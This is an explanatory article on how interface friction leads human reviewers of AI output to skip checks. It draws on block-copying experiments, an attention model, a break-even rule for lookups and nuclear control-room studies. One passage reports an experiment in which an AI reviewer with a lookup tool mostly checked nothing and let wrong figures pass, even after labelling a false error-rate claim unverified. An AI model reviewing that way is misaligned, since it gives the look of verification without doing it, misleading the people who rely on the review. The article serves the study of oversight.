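# Interface friction and shortcuts in human review of AI outputs

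## What does a person reviewing AI output need to look up, and what counts as a shortcut?

In human review of AI output, a person examines what an AI system has produced and accepts, edits or rejects it. The output may be a diagnosis, a piece of code, a graded exam or a decision about somebody's money. Such review is one form of human oversight, which *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with the authority to influence its operation or effects.

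Reviewers can seldom judge an output from its text alone. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) argues that AI generates plausible scientific work, but a reviewer has to establish whether it is reliable and can't tell that from the surface. The evidence is elsewhere, and retrieving it takes effort.

### A claim and three places to look

In an invented example used throughout, a reviewer at a health insurer checks claim decisions drafted by an AI system. One draft rejects a policyholder's claim for a knee operation. According to the draft, the policy excludes any condition treated in the twelve months before cover began, and she had physiotherapy for that knee during those months.

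The letter reads well and the reasoning follows. To find out whether it is right, the reviewer needs three things that are not on the review screen, where she accepts, edits or rejects the draft. The medical record (the source) may show that the physiotherapy was for the other knee. Earlier letters and decisions (the history) may show that a colleague confirmed in writing last spring that the insurer would cover this operation. The policy terms (the rules) may give this customer a six-month exclusion instead of a twelve-month one. Each is in a separate system. Any of these facts could overturn the rejection, and the reviewer could not detect any of them from the draft alone.

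A *lookup* is one act of consulting a source, a case history or a rule during a review, so a full check of the knee claim takes at least three. Opening the record system, finding the patient and scrolling back to the right year might take a minute and a half. This is the *information access cost*, which Morgan, Patrick and colleagues (2009), in *Improving Memory after Interruption*, define as the time and the physical and mental effort involved in accessing information. The reviewer must also read the physiotherapist's notes and decide whether they concern the same condition. *Verification cost* is the total effort of finding out whether the draft is right, including access, reading and judgement.

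*Interface friction* is the time and effort that the interface adds to a step the work requires. A second login adds friction, as does a search box that accepts only policy numbers when the draft gives only a name. A difficult medical question is hard to check on any screen, so verification can take a lot of time and effort even when the interface adds little friction. A draft with twelve links may put every source one click away and still leave the reviewer an hour of reading. *VArify* (2026), which describes a tool for checking AI answers in food science, notes that citations can require extensive source review and that having the evidence available does not ensure that anyone scrutinises it.

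A *shortcut* is a verdict given after skipping or replacing a check that the review calls for. The verdict may still be right. If the reviewer approves the rejection without opening anything, she has taken a shortcut, but she has done no harm if the physiotherapy was for the same knee and the other facts hold.

*Overreliance*, by contrast, means accepting an AI output that is wrong. *Show me the evidence* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts an incorrect diagnosis without considering whether it fits the patient's symptoms. Its definition also includes inappropriately delegating decisions to an AI system, but here the term has only the narrower sense. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, distinguish overreliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, which is a state of mind. A reviewer who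 has little trust in the AI but approves its draft in a hurry at the end of the day is still overrelying on it if the draft is wrong.

An *escape* is a wrong output that passes review. Escapes and overreliance usually occur together, but not always. If one reviewer accepts a bad draft and a second catches it, the first overrelied on the AI but there was no escape. A reviewer who replaces a wrong date with another wrong date lets an error through without accepting what the AI wrote. A reviewer may also open all three systems, misread the record and approve the letter, which is an escape without a shortcut.

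### The forms a shortcut takes

The simplest shortcut is to look nothing up. In the knee claim, nothing in the letter looks odd, so the reviewer reads it and approves it. It is natural to wait for something odd before checking further. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) describes a study of 22 professional analysts who checked AI-generated data analyses. They started by asking what the tool had done, and turned to whether the results made sense once something looked off.

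The reviewer may rely on memory instead of opening the policy terms, because she has handled many such policies and remembers a twelve-month exclusion. Morgan and colleagues found this kind of substitution in a simple copying task, where students memorized more of a pattern when uncovering it took longer. The pattern stayed the same while they copied it, but policy terms change between versions, so a reviewer who remembers last year's wording accurately can still be wrong about this year's.

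Another shortcut is judging a draft by its style. Confident, orderly prose can make a draft look as if it has been checked, and Ibrahim and colleagues warn that people confuse stylistic polish with reliability. They add that the language models of the time tended to sound confident by default and could not reliably express uncertainty. A label such as "confidence: high" on the review screen encourages the same shortcut, unless somebody has established how often drafts with that label are right.

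A reviewer may also check one claim and trust the rest. She opens the policy, finds the twelve-month exclusion as the draft states it, and leaves the medical record closed. Such a check has some value. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) put single wrong figures into short financial briefs and counted how many an AI reviewer corrected. The reviewer caught 32% of the errors with one lookup, 48% with three, and all of them with nine, which was enough to cover every line. These percentages can't be applied to people, but a person who checks only part of a draft can also miss errors in the rest. Confirming the exclusion period doesn't show whether the draft names the right knee.

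Batch approval is harder to classify. An insurer might reasonably hold the day's drafts until the afternoon and have the reviewer go through them together. It might also use a tool to pick out the drafts that most need human review, and Sterz and colleagues say such preselection can help oversight. Batch approval becomes a shortcut when the reviewer opens only three of forty drafts and approves them all with one click.

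Finally, the reviewer can pass the check to another AI, for instance by pasting the letter into a chatbot and asking if it is correct. Without the record, the correspondence and the policy, the chatbot has only the letter to go on, as she did. An AI with access to the documents may still not check them. Lijo gave his AI reviewer a lookup tool and told it that the drafting model erred in 3% of briefs, when the true rate was 30%. The AI looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and nine of the 40 briefs went out with a wrong figure. In another 40 reviews, Lijo also told it to treat claims about the drafting model's track record as unverified. In 26 of these, it called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing.

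*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared aids for judging AI answers and found that participants who had an explanation written by a language model accepted more answers than those who had only the source document. Participants with the explanation were also worse at detecting errors. The paper suggests that they may have been avoiding effort when an answer combined several pieces of material, but its measurements do not establish this.

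### When skipping a check is sensible

Skipping a check is not always a fault. If a draft approves a thirty-euro prescription, three lookups may well cost the insurer more than a mistake would. Lijo argues that checking is no longer worthwhile once errors are rare enough, given the cost of a check and the cost of a missed error. The next section discusses this rule. Sterz and colleagues also accept that it can be rational to turn one's attention elsewhere when a system works reliably.

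*When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) models a decision-maker who knows exactly how accurate she and the AI are. Without being lazy or confused, she still sometimes relies too much on the AI, accepting its advice on cases where her own judgement is better, because the effort of working out an answer outweighs the expected gain.

In that model, the person who decides also bears the penalty for a wrong decision. At the insurer, however, the reviewer spends the time on a lookup, while the policyholder suffers if the operation goes unpaid. A lookup may therefore be well worth making for the policyholder's sake even when it isn't worth the reviewer's time.

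She also needs to know how often the drafts are wrong, and she can't learn this from a long run of approvals if she didn't check the drafts. By the statistical rule that Lijo uses, a reviewer has to check about 300 drafts and find no errors before claiming with 95% confidence that fewer than one in a hundred is wrong. Few reviewers will have a record of that many checks.

So skipping a check is a failure of review when the review exists to make that check and nobody with the relevant evidence decided it could be dropped. If the insurer assures customers that a person compares every rejection with the medical file, a reviewer who doesn't open the file has failed, even if every draft that day is right. Friction makes this failure more likely because it tempts reviewers to skip checks based on how much effort they take instead of how much they matter. If the policy archive is the slowest of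 the three systems, reviewers will be most tempted to skip the policy terms, whether or not that is where the AI makes its mistakes.

### Other reasons why errors get through

A reviewer can miss an error for reasons other than friction. To judge whether friction was the cause, it helps to ask whether the reviewer would still have missed the error with the record, the letters and the policy all open beside the draft.

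Reviewing AI output under severe time pressure can be difficult even when there is little to look up. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists twenty minutes to review 82 AI-graded exam answers, or about fifteen seconds per answer. The participants had the model solution on paper, so they had little to look up. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

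Rare errors are a separate problem because people are more likely to miss a target when it seldom appears. Researchers on visual search call this the low-prevalence effect. Fatigue weakens attention even when the documents are in view. Lack of expertise matters at the last step, since a reviewer who does not know what a meniscus is can open the right record and learn nothing from it. Trust in automation affects the review earlier, by making the lookup seem unnecessary. Its harmful form is usually called automation bias, which means using a system's output instead of looking for information oneself.

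In practice these causes mix. Trust makes a lookup seem less useful and friction makes it take more effort, so either can lead a reviewer to skip it. A tired reviewer probably minds a second login more than a rested reviewer does. Studies that vary only the effort needed to reach the source are therefore more useful here than error counts from a busy office.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

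Sterz and colleagues hold that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if four conditions are met, each to a degree that suits the setting.

- *Causal power*: the person can make a relevant difference. When the reviewer rejects the draft, the letter does not go out.
- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to know what would reduce it. Here that means knowing which knee, what the insurer promised and which exclusion applies.
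- *Self-control*: she can decide on a course of action and carry it through, which severe lack of sleep or a numbingly dull job may prevent.
- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to do what the role is for. A reviewer who cares only about clearing the queue fails on this one.

Friction mainly affects epistemic access. When the policy archive is slow, the reviewer can still use the "reject" button, but she knows less about what she is reviewing. A reviewer who has passwords to three systems but has opened none of them knows only what the AI has written. Sterz and colleagues do not list friction as a separate factor, but they say that oversight improves when people can adapt an interface to display additional information, and they place that improvement under epistemic access.

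Twenty extra logins a day may weaken a reviewer's intention to check carefully, though that is a guess. There is better evidence that people don't always retrieve information available to them. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Effects of Interface Management Tasks On Crew Performance and Safety* (2002) reports that control-room operators were reluctant to retrieve displays even when their workload was not high. The conditions for effective oversight also depend on one another. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports that, among people overseeing a drone that crashed, those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash than those with one. Where the aim is to prevent bad outcomes, the paper recommends that designers prioritize epistemic access and make sure the overseer can affect what happens.

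### Approval beforehand and review afterwards

The reviewer in the example approves each letter before the insurer sends it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call this role a gate, since no decision can take effect without her. They contrast it with a switch, where the system runs by default and a person can step in to change or stop it. The term "gate" describes only cause and effect, so a mandatory sign-off counts as one even if it has become routine and she clicks without checking the letter. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, conclude that a gate passed as a matter of routine provides no oversight.

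The insurer could instead send the letters automatically and have someone review last week's decisions on Monday. Baum and Laux treat this as asynchronous oversight, in which the reviewer can correct the system's future behavior but is too late to stop the decision she is reviewing. The distinction depends on whether she can intervene before the output takes effect, so reviewing a batch held for release until the afternoon still counts as approval beforehand. Skipping a lookup before release may let a wrong rejection reach the patient, while skipping one on Monday leaves uncorrected both a rejection the patient has already received and the system fault that produced it.

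Faas, Dargasz and colleagues studied an arrangement of the second kind for three months. Eight university tutors read logs of conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 statistics students, and each commented on at least five conversations a week. The logs carried no names or other identifiers, so the tutors could not look up an individual student's history. The tutors' comments were incorporated into the assistant only once during the study. The tutors disliked how repetitive the task was, and even after the researchers redesigned the interface, the tutors remained unsure whether their comments made any difference.

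## Why does a little extra effort change what people check?

The reviewer of the knee claim can open the policy terms or rely on her memory of them. Nobody tells her which to do, and she probably decides quickly. Psychologists have studied the same choice in much smaller tasks, where looking at the information takes about a second, and found that people rely more on memory when looking takes even slightly longer.

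One explanation is the *soft constraints hypothesis*. Hard constraints determine what a person can do. For example, a cash machine pays out only after the customer has inserted a card and typed a PIN. Soft constraints affect which of the possible methods a person is likely to choose. Gray and Fu (2004), in *Soft constraints in interactive behavior*, propose that in routine work people automatically choose the method that takes the least effort, measured in time. Half a second spent remembering something counts the same as half a second spent moving the mouse. If a display takes longer to consult than memory, people will therefore tend to use memory, even if the display is always right and memory is sometimes wrong.

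### Copying blocks

Fu and Gray (2000) tested this idea in *Memory versus Perceptual-Motor Tradeoffs in a Blocks World Task* with 48 students who copied patterns of colored blocks on a computer. One window held the pattern, a second held spare blocks, and the students built their copy in a third. Covers hid all three windows, and students could open only one at a time. To see the pattern, one group held down a key, another moved the cursor into the pattern window, and a third moved the cursor there and then waited one second.

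The students who had to wait opened the pattern less often, looked at it for longer and placed more blocks after each look. They went straight to the spare blocks without looking at the pattern again for 58% of the blocks they placed, compared with 33% in the key group and 38% in the cursor group.

The wait also led them to make more mistakes, with 0.68 errors per pattern against 0.41 in the key group and 0.33 in the cursor group. They corrected most of these before declaring the pattern finished. The remaining errors (0.14, 0.10 and 0.08 per pattern) did not differ significantly between the groups, so the experiment does not show that the wait made the finished copies worse.

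Fu and Gray also counted how often students went back and forth between the copy and the pattern without a block in hand. These comparisons are the experiment's closest equivalent to a reviewer's check, although students may also have made them to see which blocks were still missing. The key group made 0.57 per pattern, significantly more than the cursor group (0.31) or the group that had to wait (0.17).

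Hardiess, Basten and Mallot (2011), in *Acquisition vs. Memorization Trade-Offs Are Modulated by Walking Distance and Pattern Complexity*, had people copy a pattern of blocks by walking between the pattern, the spare blocks and the copy. When the walks were longer or the patterns simpler, participants more often memorized large parts of the pattern and rebuilt them without going back to look. Gray, Schoelles and Myers (2004), in *Strategy Constancy Amidst Implementation Differences*, found that small changes in the effort of getting information also altered the strategies people used to make a decision.

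### Relying on memory when the answer is available

In a 2004 study, Gray and Fu asked 72 students to program a simulated video recorder. For each show, students had to set the start time, end time, day and channel, and repeat the task until they got everything right twice in a row. A window below the recorder held the show's details.

The students were in three groups of 24. The free-access group could see the details the whole time. The gray-box group had to click on a gray box to see the details under it. The memory-test group had the same boxes but first had to memorize the details and pass a test on them. Gray and Fu used earlier models of perception, movement and memory to estimate how long students in each group would need to look at a detail or recall it.

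| Group | Time to look | Time to recall |
|---|---|---|
| Free access | 0.5 seconds | 0.5–1 second |
| Gray box | 1–1.5 seconds | 0.5–1 second |
| Memory test | 1–1.5 seconds | 0.1–0.3 seconds |

By these estimates, recalling a detail usually took the gray-box group less time than clicking, but they had not learned the details well. The memory-test group had even more reason to use memory, and their memory was reliable.

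The gray-box students opened a box only 1.3 times per correct attempt, although each attempt had four details to set. They mostly looked just before entering a detail and hardly ever while entering it or right after, so any checking they did of their entries was against memory.

The memory-test group needed significantly fewer attempts than either other group. Students in the other two groups kept submitting wrong settings even though they could see the right ones with a glance or a click. Each failure kept them in the experiment longer, and they could have prevented it by checking their settings against the window before submitting. Gray and Fu conclude that saving a moment at each step can lead to worse results overall.

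The evidence for the effect of the click itself is weaker. The gray-box group needed more attempts than the free-access group, but not significantly more. In a second experiment, Gray and Fu tracked the eyes of eight students who could see the details the whole time. They consulted the details 4.3 times as often as the gray-box group had. That figure compares glances in one small experiment with clicks in another, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

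These tasks also differ from reviewing AI output. The students relied on their memory of something they had already seen instead of looking it up. The insurer's reviewer can do the same with the policy terms, but she has never seen this patient's medical record. If she doesn't open it, she has only the draft's account of it. A slow record system could plausibly encourage her to leave it closed too, but these experiments did not test that.

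### Saving time or sparing memory

The rival explanation is the *minimum-memory hypothesis*, which holds that people try to avoid using memory, even if they have to spend more time looking. It draws on a 1995 block-copying experiment by Ballard, Hayhoe and Pelz, who left all the windows in view. Participants usually looked at the pattern once for a block's color and again for its position, which took about 3 seconds, even though taking in both at one look took 1.5 seconds.

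*The Soft Constraints Hypothesis* (Gray, Sims and colleagues, 2006) pointed out a problem with that comparison. The participants used the faster method only for the last few blocks, after they had seen the pattern many times. They may have memorized it gradually, in which case the 1.5 seconds leaves out most of the time memorizing took.

Gray and colleagues then ran three block-copying experiments of their own. In the first, they compared a key press, a cursor movement and a one-second wait. In the second, they changed the size of the button that opened the pattern, because a small target takes longer to hit. Students opened the pattern 5.1 times when the button filled the window and 3.5 times when it was 8 pixels wide. In the third, they varied only the delay before an eight-block pattern appeared.

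| Delay (seconds) | Looks at the pattern | Length of first look (seconds) | Blocks placed correctly after first look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 0.4 | 4.5 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 3.7 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| 1.6 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| 3.2 | 2.9 | 4.6 | 3.6 |

The change is gradual. There is no delay at which students suddenly switch from looking to remembering.

Gray and colleagues acknowledge that these results do not rule out weaker versions of the minimum-memory hypothesis, because a person who prefers to spare her memory will still use it more once looking takes long enough. They therefore built a computer model optimized only to finish each pattern as quickly as possible. At each look, the model could try to memorize between one and eight blocks. Memorizing more blocks meant fewer looks, but it took longer and some blocks would be forgotten. The model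 learned how long each choice took on average through trial and error across 100,000 practice patterns at each delay.

With no delay, the fastest choice on the first look was to memorize two blocks, and the whole pattern then took about 26.4 seconds. The worst choice added only a second and a half. With a 3.2-second delay, trying to memorize all eight was fastest. Since people do not always find the fastest option, the model chose to memorize *k* blocks with probability

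p(k) = exp(U_k / t) / [exp(U_1 / t) + … + exp(U_8 / t)]

Here U_k is minus the expected time in seconds, so faster options have higher values, and *t* sets how random the choice is. With the value of *t* that best fitted the students' behavior, the model gives an 88.5% chance of choosing the faster of two options that differ by one second.

Gray and colleagues fitted the model's four adjustable settings to the number of blocks that students placed after the first look. With the same settings, the model also closely matched how often and how long students looked. This is good evidence that saving time is enough to explain the behavior. It is weaker evidence that people have no preference for sparing memory, because Gray and colleagues did not build a competing model based on the minimum-memory hypothesis. They knew of no version of that hypothesis specific enough to program.

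If people preferred to avoid using memory, reviewers would tolerate some delay from a slow policy archive before they stopped opening the policy terms. On the soft constraints account, people have no such preference, and even a short delay leads reviewers to rely on memory for some terms they would otherwise look up.

However, the hypothesis concerns actions that take between a third of a second and three seconds. Opening a document in another system can take ten times as long, and a reviewer may consciously decide whether to bother. Gray and Fu predicted that plant operators would rely on memory even more if they had to get up and cross a room to read a display. They did not test this, although the walking experiment is consistent with it.

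### Habits that outlast the delay

*The influence of training and experience on memory strategy* (Patrick, Morgan and colleagues, 2015) found that when a delay makes people rely on memory, removing the delay only partly undoes the effect. The Psychonomic Society's article about the experiment, *The transcendental mind*, describes three groups who copied ten block patterns with no delay. Before that, one group had copied 30 patterns with a 2.5-second delay, another had copied 30 without one, and the third had no practice.

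During practice, the group with the delay correctly placed 3.45 blocks after the first look, compared with 2.15 for the group without it. Once the delay was gone, the figures were 2.86 and 2.14, so more than half of the difference remained. The two groups made similar numbers of errors. Memorizing can even help, for instance when someone interrupts the work, as a later section discusses.

The experiment followed people for only ten patterns after the delay ended, so it doesn't show how long the habit would last in a job. But it suggests that an insurer that speeds up its archive should not expect reviewers to change their behavior the same day. A reviewer who has worked from memory for two years may keep doing it, and a one-afternoon trial could make a useful improvement look like a failure.

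### Salience, effort, expectancy and value

Besides using her memory, a reviewer can look at something else instead. The psychologist Christopher Wickens and his colleagues developed a model of where people direct their attention, called SEEV after its four factors: salience, effort, expectancy and value. The usual formula is

P(A) = s·S − ef·EF + ex·EX + v·V

P(A) is how likely a person is to look at area A. *S* is how much the area stands out, and *EF* is the effort of moving attention there from where the person is looking now. *EX* is how strongly the person expects to find new information there, and *V* is how much that information matters to the task. The lower-case letters are weights, which vary by setting. Effort has a minus sign because it makes a look less likely.

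In the knee claim, the draft is in the middle of the review screen and takes no effort to look at. The medical record is in a closed system, so it can't catch the reviewer's eye. Opening it takes effort, and if the last fifty drafts were fine, she doesn't expect to learn much from it. Only the record's value favors opening it. Because the formula adds the factors together, the other three can outweigh that value even when it is high.

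The evidence for SEEV comes largely from aviation. Wickens, Sebok and colleagues report a correlation of 0.85 between the model's predictions and how pilots divided their attention across a realistic 747 cockpit. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009) used the same four factors to direct the attention of a simulated operator in design software. Expectancy is a particular problem when errors are rare. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) extended the model to predict when pilots fail to notice unexpected events that affect safety, and checked it against data from earlier studies of such failures.

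SEEV is useful for listing what competes with a lookup, but its weights from pilots should not be applied to claims reviewers, because a pilot's instruments are already in view, unlike the information a claims reviewer has to look up.

### When is a lookup worth making?

Neither SEEV nor the copying experiments show how many lookups a reviewer *should* make. To work that out, it helps to compare the effort a lookup takes with what it is expected to save. Fu and Gray make this kind of comparison for memory search with the formula E = PG − C, where *P* is the estimated chance of finding the item, *G* is the gain from finding it and *C* is the cost of searching. The search is worth continuing as long as *E* is above zero.

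A lookup during review can follow the same reasoning. It prevents a loss only if the draft is wrong and the lookup reveals the error. Let *p* be the chance that the draft contains an error of the kind the lookup could reveal, and *d* the chance that the lookup does reveal it if it is there. The chance of catching an error is then p × d. If *L* is the loss that catching it prevents and *c* is the verification cost, the reviewer should look it up if

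p × d × L > c

The loss, L, and the time the lookup takes, c, must be in the same unit, here minutes. The lookup is worthwhile when the chance of error is above the break-even value, c / (d × L).

Suppose the policy terms take 26 seconds to reach in a separate system, or 4 seconds through a link on the review screen (a later section explains how to estimate such times). Reading the relevant clause takes 20 seconds either way. The lookup reveals nine in ten errors, so *d* is 0.9, and a missed error takes 60 minutes of work to fix.

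With the separate system, verification takes 46 seconds, or about 0.77 minutes. Dividing this by 0.9 × 60 gives a break-even chance of about 1.4%. With the link, verification takes 24 seconds and the break-even chance is about 0.7%.

If one draft in a hundred is wrong, a lookup saves 0.01 × 0.9 × 60 = 0.54 minutes on average, or about 32 seconds. That justifies spending 24 seconds of the reviewer's time but not 46, so the extra 22 seconds of access time are enough to make it sensible to skip the check.

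This assumes that the reviewer counts the whole loss, but much of it falls on the policyholder and on whoever handles the appeal. If the reviewer bears only 5 of the 60 minutes and counts only those, her break-even points are much higher.

| Access time | Verification cost | Break-even chance of error if she counts 60 minutes | Break-even chance of error if she counts 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
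| 26 seconds | 46 seconds | 1.4% | 17% |
| 4 seconds | 24 seconds | 0.7% | 9% |

If 1% of drafts were wrong, she would now skip the lookup in both cases. Even if she could reach the policy terms instantly, the 20 seconds of reading would be worthwhile for her only if more than about 7% of drafts were wrong. Faster access brings her closer to checking as often as the insurer would want, but most of the difference comes from who bears the loss.

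Sixty minutes is also a low estimate of the loss, since it counts office work but not the harm to a patient who goes without an operation. If the insurer counted a wrong rejection as a loss of ten hours, the break-even chance with the slow system would fall to about 0.14%. People who disagree about whether a check is worthwhile may therefore be disagreeing about the size of *L*.

The medical record needs a separate calculation because it has its own chance of revealing an error and its own access time. In the earlier example, reaching the right year took a minute and a half, so with the other figures unchanged, the break-even chance would be about 3.4%. If a reviewer following the rule thought errors were equally likely in both, she would open the policy terms more readily than the record.

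### Where the rule fails

People often don't know *p*. In one experiment, researchers told participants that an automated aid was 90%, 75% or 60% reliable, although it was 75% reliable for everyone. At the start, participants expected the reliability they had been told. A reviewer who hears that the drafts are "almost always right" may therefore use too low a value for *p* and reach the wrong answer even if they apply the rule correctly.

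The rule also leaves out the value of what a reviewer learns about *p* from a lookup. An organization can make up for this by having reviewers check a random sample of drafts regardless of the rule.

Warning people about errors should raise their estimate of *p*, and making them responsible should raise the loss they count. *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias* (2023) reports mixed results from an experiment in which people chose job applicants with an AI system. In one detailed layer of the data, participants warned about system errors made 22 clicks on average, those given responsibility for the decision made 14.5, and a control group made 12.5. But the warned group spent less time than the control group on another layer, 121 seconds against 234. Individuals within each group also differed widely, so the averages are weak evidence of how any one reviewer would respond.

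Another experiment directly varied the penalty for errors and the burden of verification. Sixteen adults aged 65 to 74 and sixteen aged 18 to 28 did a counting task with an imperfect decision aid. The researchers recorded how often participants agreed with the aid without counting for themselves. Participants did this less when the penalty for errors was larger, as the rule predicts. They tended to rely on the aid too little overall, and the older adults adjusted less to these changes than the younger ones.

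According to the published abstract, participants relied on the aid *more* when verification cost was lower, which is the opposite of what the rule predicts. This may be a slip in the wording, but as reported, the experiment supports what the rule says about losses and not what it says about verification cost. A later section covers subsequent experiments with AI advice that test the weighing of costs and benefits more directly.

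The value of a minute can also change during the day. When the queue is long, 46 seconds spent on one draft leaves 46 seconds less for the others, so *c* is effectively higher. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025) reports that people relied more on a simulated face-recognition system when they had less time. When the system was wrong, their accuracy fell by 44% under high time pressure and 31% under low time pressure, but the difference was not statistically significant. The system made only two errors in each condition, too few to show whether time pressure makes people accept more of its errors.

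Finally, most reviewers don't do this calculation for every draft. They settle into a routine, which can stay the same when the numbers change. If the insurer replaces the 26-second route with the 4-second link, more lookups immediately become worthwhile under the rule, but a reviewer who has stopped opening the policy terms may not notice the link. Similarly, if the insurer installs a new version of the AI system that makes more mistakes, *p* goes up, but she may keep approving drafts as before.

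## What happened when control rooms moved to computer screens?

The copying and programming experiments tested students on small, unfamiliar tasks. Control room operators, by contrast, are trained professionals who use the same interface every working day. When nuclear and chemical plants moved from wall panels to computer screens, operators could access far more information but had to retrieve most of it themselves. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a two-volume study of the effects in 2002.

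In an older nuclear control room, alarms, gauges and switches have fixed places on large panels. Operators "walk the boards", going from panel to panel to read the gauges and work the controls. Everything near them is in view, and experienced operators can scan a panel and recognize an unusual pattern with little effort.

A computer-based control room is much smaller. Operators sit at consoles, and the system may hold thousands of display pages, but the screens can show only a few at a time. The researcher David Woods and his colleagues called this limited view the *keyhole effect*. To see anything else, operators have to know that the right page exists, remember where it is and open it, often in place of a page they were using.

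### Working on the interface instead of the plant

Operators have to open pages to monitor or control the plant, but opening a page is not itself monitoring or control. The study calls such actions *interface management tasks* and lists five kinds. The last column gives equivalents from the insurance example.

| Task | What the operator does | In the knee claim |
|---|---|---|
| Configuring | Sets up the workstation | Choosing which systems to keep open for the day |
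| Navigating | Finds and opens a particular display or control | Opening the record system and finding the patient |
| Arranging | Adjusts how information appears within or across displays | Moving the record beside the draft |
| Interrogating | Asks the system about itself, such as how recent a file is | Checking that the policy terms are the current version |
| Automating | Creates shortcuts for the other tasks | Bookmarking the policy archive |

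In most laboratory studies of people doing two tasks at once, the tasks are unrelated, so neglecting one simply leaves more attention for the other. An operator who neglects the interface also loses information needed to run the plant. The researchers therefore proposed two ways in which performance could suffer when the work is demanding:

- *Resource-limited effect*: handling the interface takes attention away from the plant. An operator searching for a page may miss a change in pressure.
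- *Data-limited effect*: the operator concentrates on the plant and stops retrieving pages, so she has only the information already on the screens.

If a claims reviewer forgets what she was checking while she searches the record system, that is the resource-limited effect. If she approves the draft without opening a record that contained something she needed, her performance is data-limited.

### What the researchers observed

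The researchers reviewed published studies and interviewed at least ten specialists, including engineers at three reactor vendors, an anesthesiologist and a manager who designed interfaces for a bank or similar institution. They visited plants, where operators demonstrated tasks such as finding the right display after an alarm. The researchers counted seven facilities, but their detailed volume describes five plants at three sites: two nuclear plants outside the United States and three chemical plants at one American facility. They also drew on two simulator studies that the NRC had carried out mainly for other purposes.

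Some of the evidence for the resource-limited effect comes from outside control rooms. Professional truck drivers kept to their lanes less well on real roads while using a phone, a radio or a text messaging system. In a simulated factory, thirty engineers made decisions about manufacturing resources using overlapping windows, side-by-side windows or two monitors. Those with overlapping windows took the longest, and their accuracy was about 8 to 12% lower. The lower accuracy suggests that moving windows around interfered with their decisions as well as taking time.

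During a simulation at one of the nuclear plants, an operator got lost among the displays for about 20 minutes. A supervisor came to help, and together they tried to explain the readings, but neither realized that they were looking at the wrong display.

The simulator studies give the best evidence for the data-limited effect. In one, six two-person crews of professional operators each completed 16 trials with different alarm displays. When the alarm list ran to more than one page, operators were reluctant to scroll to the older alarms, and some stopped scrolling once they were busy. Under high workload, they generally abandoned the lists and used the alarm tiles, which had fixed positions. They also didn't want to close their graphs to make room for more alarms.

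In the other simulator study, researchers watched five crews deal with plant disturbances. The crews chose a set of graphs at the start and rarely opened or changed a display after that. Operators said they wouldn't have time to set up a new graph in an emergency, and they wanted ready-made displays that opened with one click.

The researchers observed professionals in realistic conditions instead of relying on the professionals' own accounts. But the observations don't show how often an unopened page held information that would have changed a crew's decision.

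A consultant told the researchers about a case in which it did matter. In 1984, operators at a gas-cooled reactor missed high-temperature alarms for two fuel channels. The alarms appeared as lines of text, about 24 to a page, and seem to have scrolled off the screen before anyone noticed them. Half an hour later, computer scans highlighted the problem and staff shut the reactor down. The plant then enlarged and refurbished its interface.

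People in other jobs also tried to avoid navigation. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission cites research on physicians who used a new computer-based patient monitor. They put the most important variables on the screen together and left them there, creating a fixed display like those on older equipment. Some users of such a monitor connected input modules that carried no data, because this made the system arrange the screen as they wanted.

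### Leaving pages closed when there was time to open them

High workload would explain much of this behavior, but the researchers found that some operators were reluctant to open displays even when workload was not high. Staff at the chemical plants said these operators opened a limited set of displays at the start of a shift and relied on them instead of searching the system for signs of trouble. Some operators waited for an alarm before acting, although plant managers discouraged this.

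At one of these plants, an operator didn't open the displays that would have explained a series of alarms, apparently because he thought they were nuisance alarms. He missed the early stages of a serious cascading failure, which an operator on the next shift detected. The console had only four screens, so operators monitored alarms through summaries that each covered a group of variables, and the researchers reported that this may have contributed. Friction was probably only part of the cause, since an operator who thinks he knows what an alarm means has little reason to investigate it, even if the display is easy to open.

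In an appendix to the study, the NRC reports on interviews at one of the nuclear plants, which had more than 1,100 displays. Experienced operators kept preferred sets of displays on their screens. Staff estimated that operators changed displays 20 to 25 times in an 11-hour period under normal conditions, or about once every half hour, and 50 to 60 times on a busy shift.

Operators changed displays more often when they were busy, but this does not necessarily contradict the data-limited effect. A busy shift gives them more reasons to look at something new, and nobody estimated how many changes the work required. A low number of changes does not prove neglect either, because a well-chosen set of displays may be enough for a quiet shift, and this plant still had many conventional controls and alarm tiles in view.

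The researchers suggest that operators may be reluctant because they don't know where information is or how to set up a display. At the same nuclear plant, operators sometimes had to find a component's number on a paper diagram before they could find its page on the computer.

Operators there also said they would generally walk to a screen with the right shortcut button instead of using the menus on the nearest one. The menus added a step and could add a delay of up to six seconds, and the light pens for selecting items sometimes misfired. Walking was the easier way to get the information here, despite Gray and Fu's prediction about crossing a room, so distance alone is a poor measure of friction.

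The finding about low workload is especially relevant to AI review, because reviewers may also skip lookups when they aren't busy. It is less certain than the simulator findings because it comes mainly from interviews, and the researchers did not measure how often operators left useful pages closed when they had time to open them.

### Judging the risk to safety

Operators could skip some displays without making a plant less safe. To examine this, the researchers asked four experts to assess an imaginary change that introduced computerized displays, computerized procedures and on-screen controls to a conventional control room. The change combined features from the sites the researchers had visited. The experts specialized in interface design, plant operations, risk assessment and the safety reports that plants prepare for the regulator.

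Working alone, each expert answered seven questions, and then the group agreed on joint answers. The questions included whether the change could make a known type of accident more probable or its consequences worse. A single answer of "likely" was enough to classify the change as "likely to be potentially safety significant". The experts answered "likely" to five of the seven.

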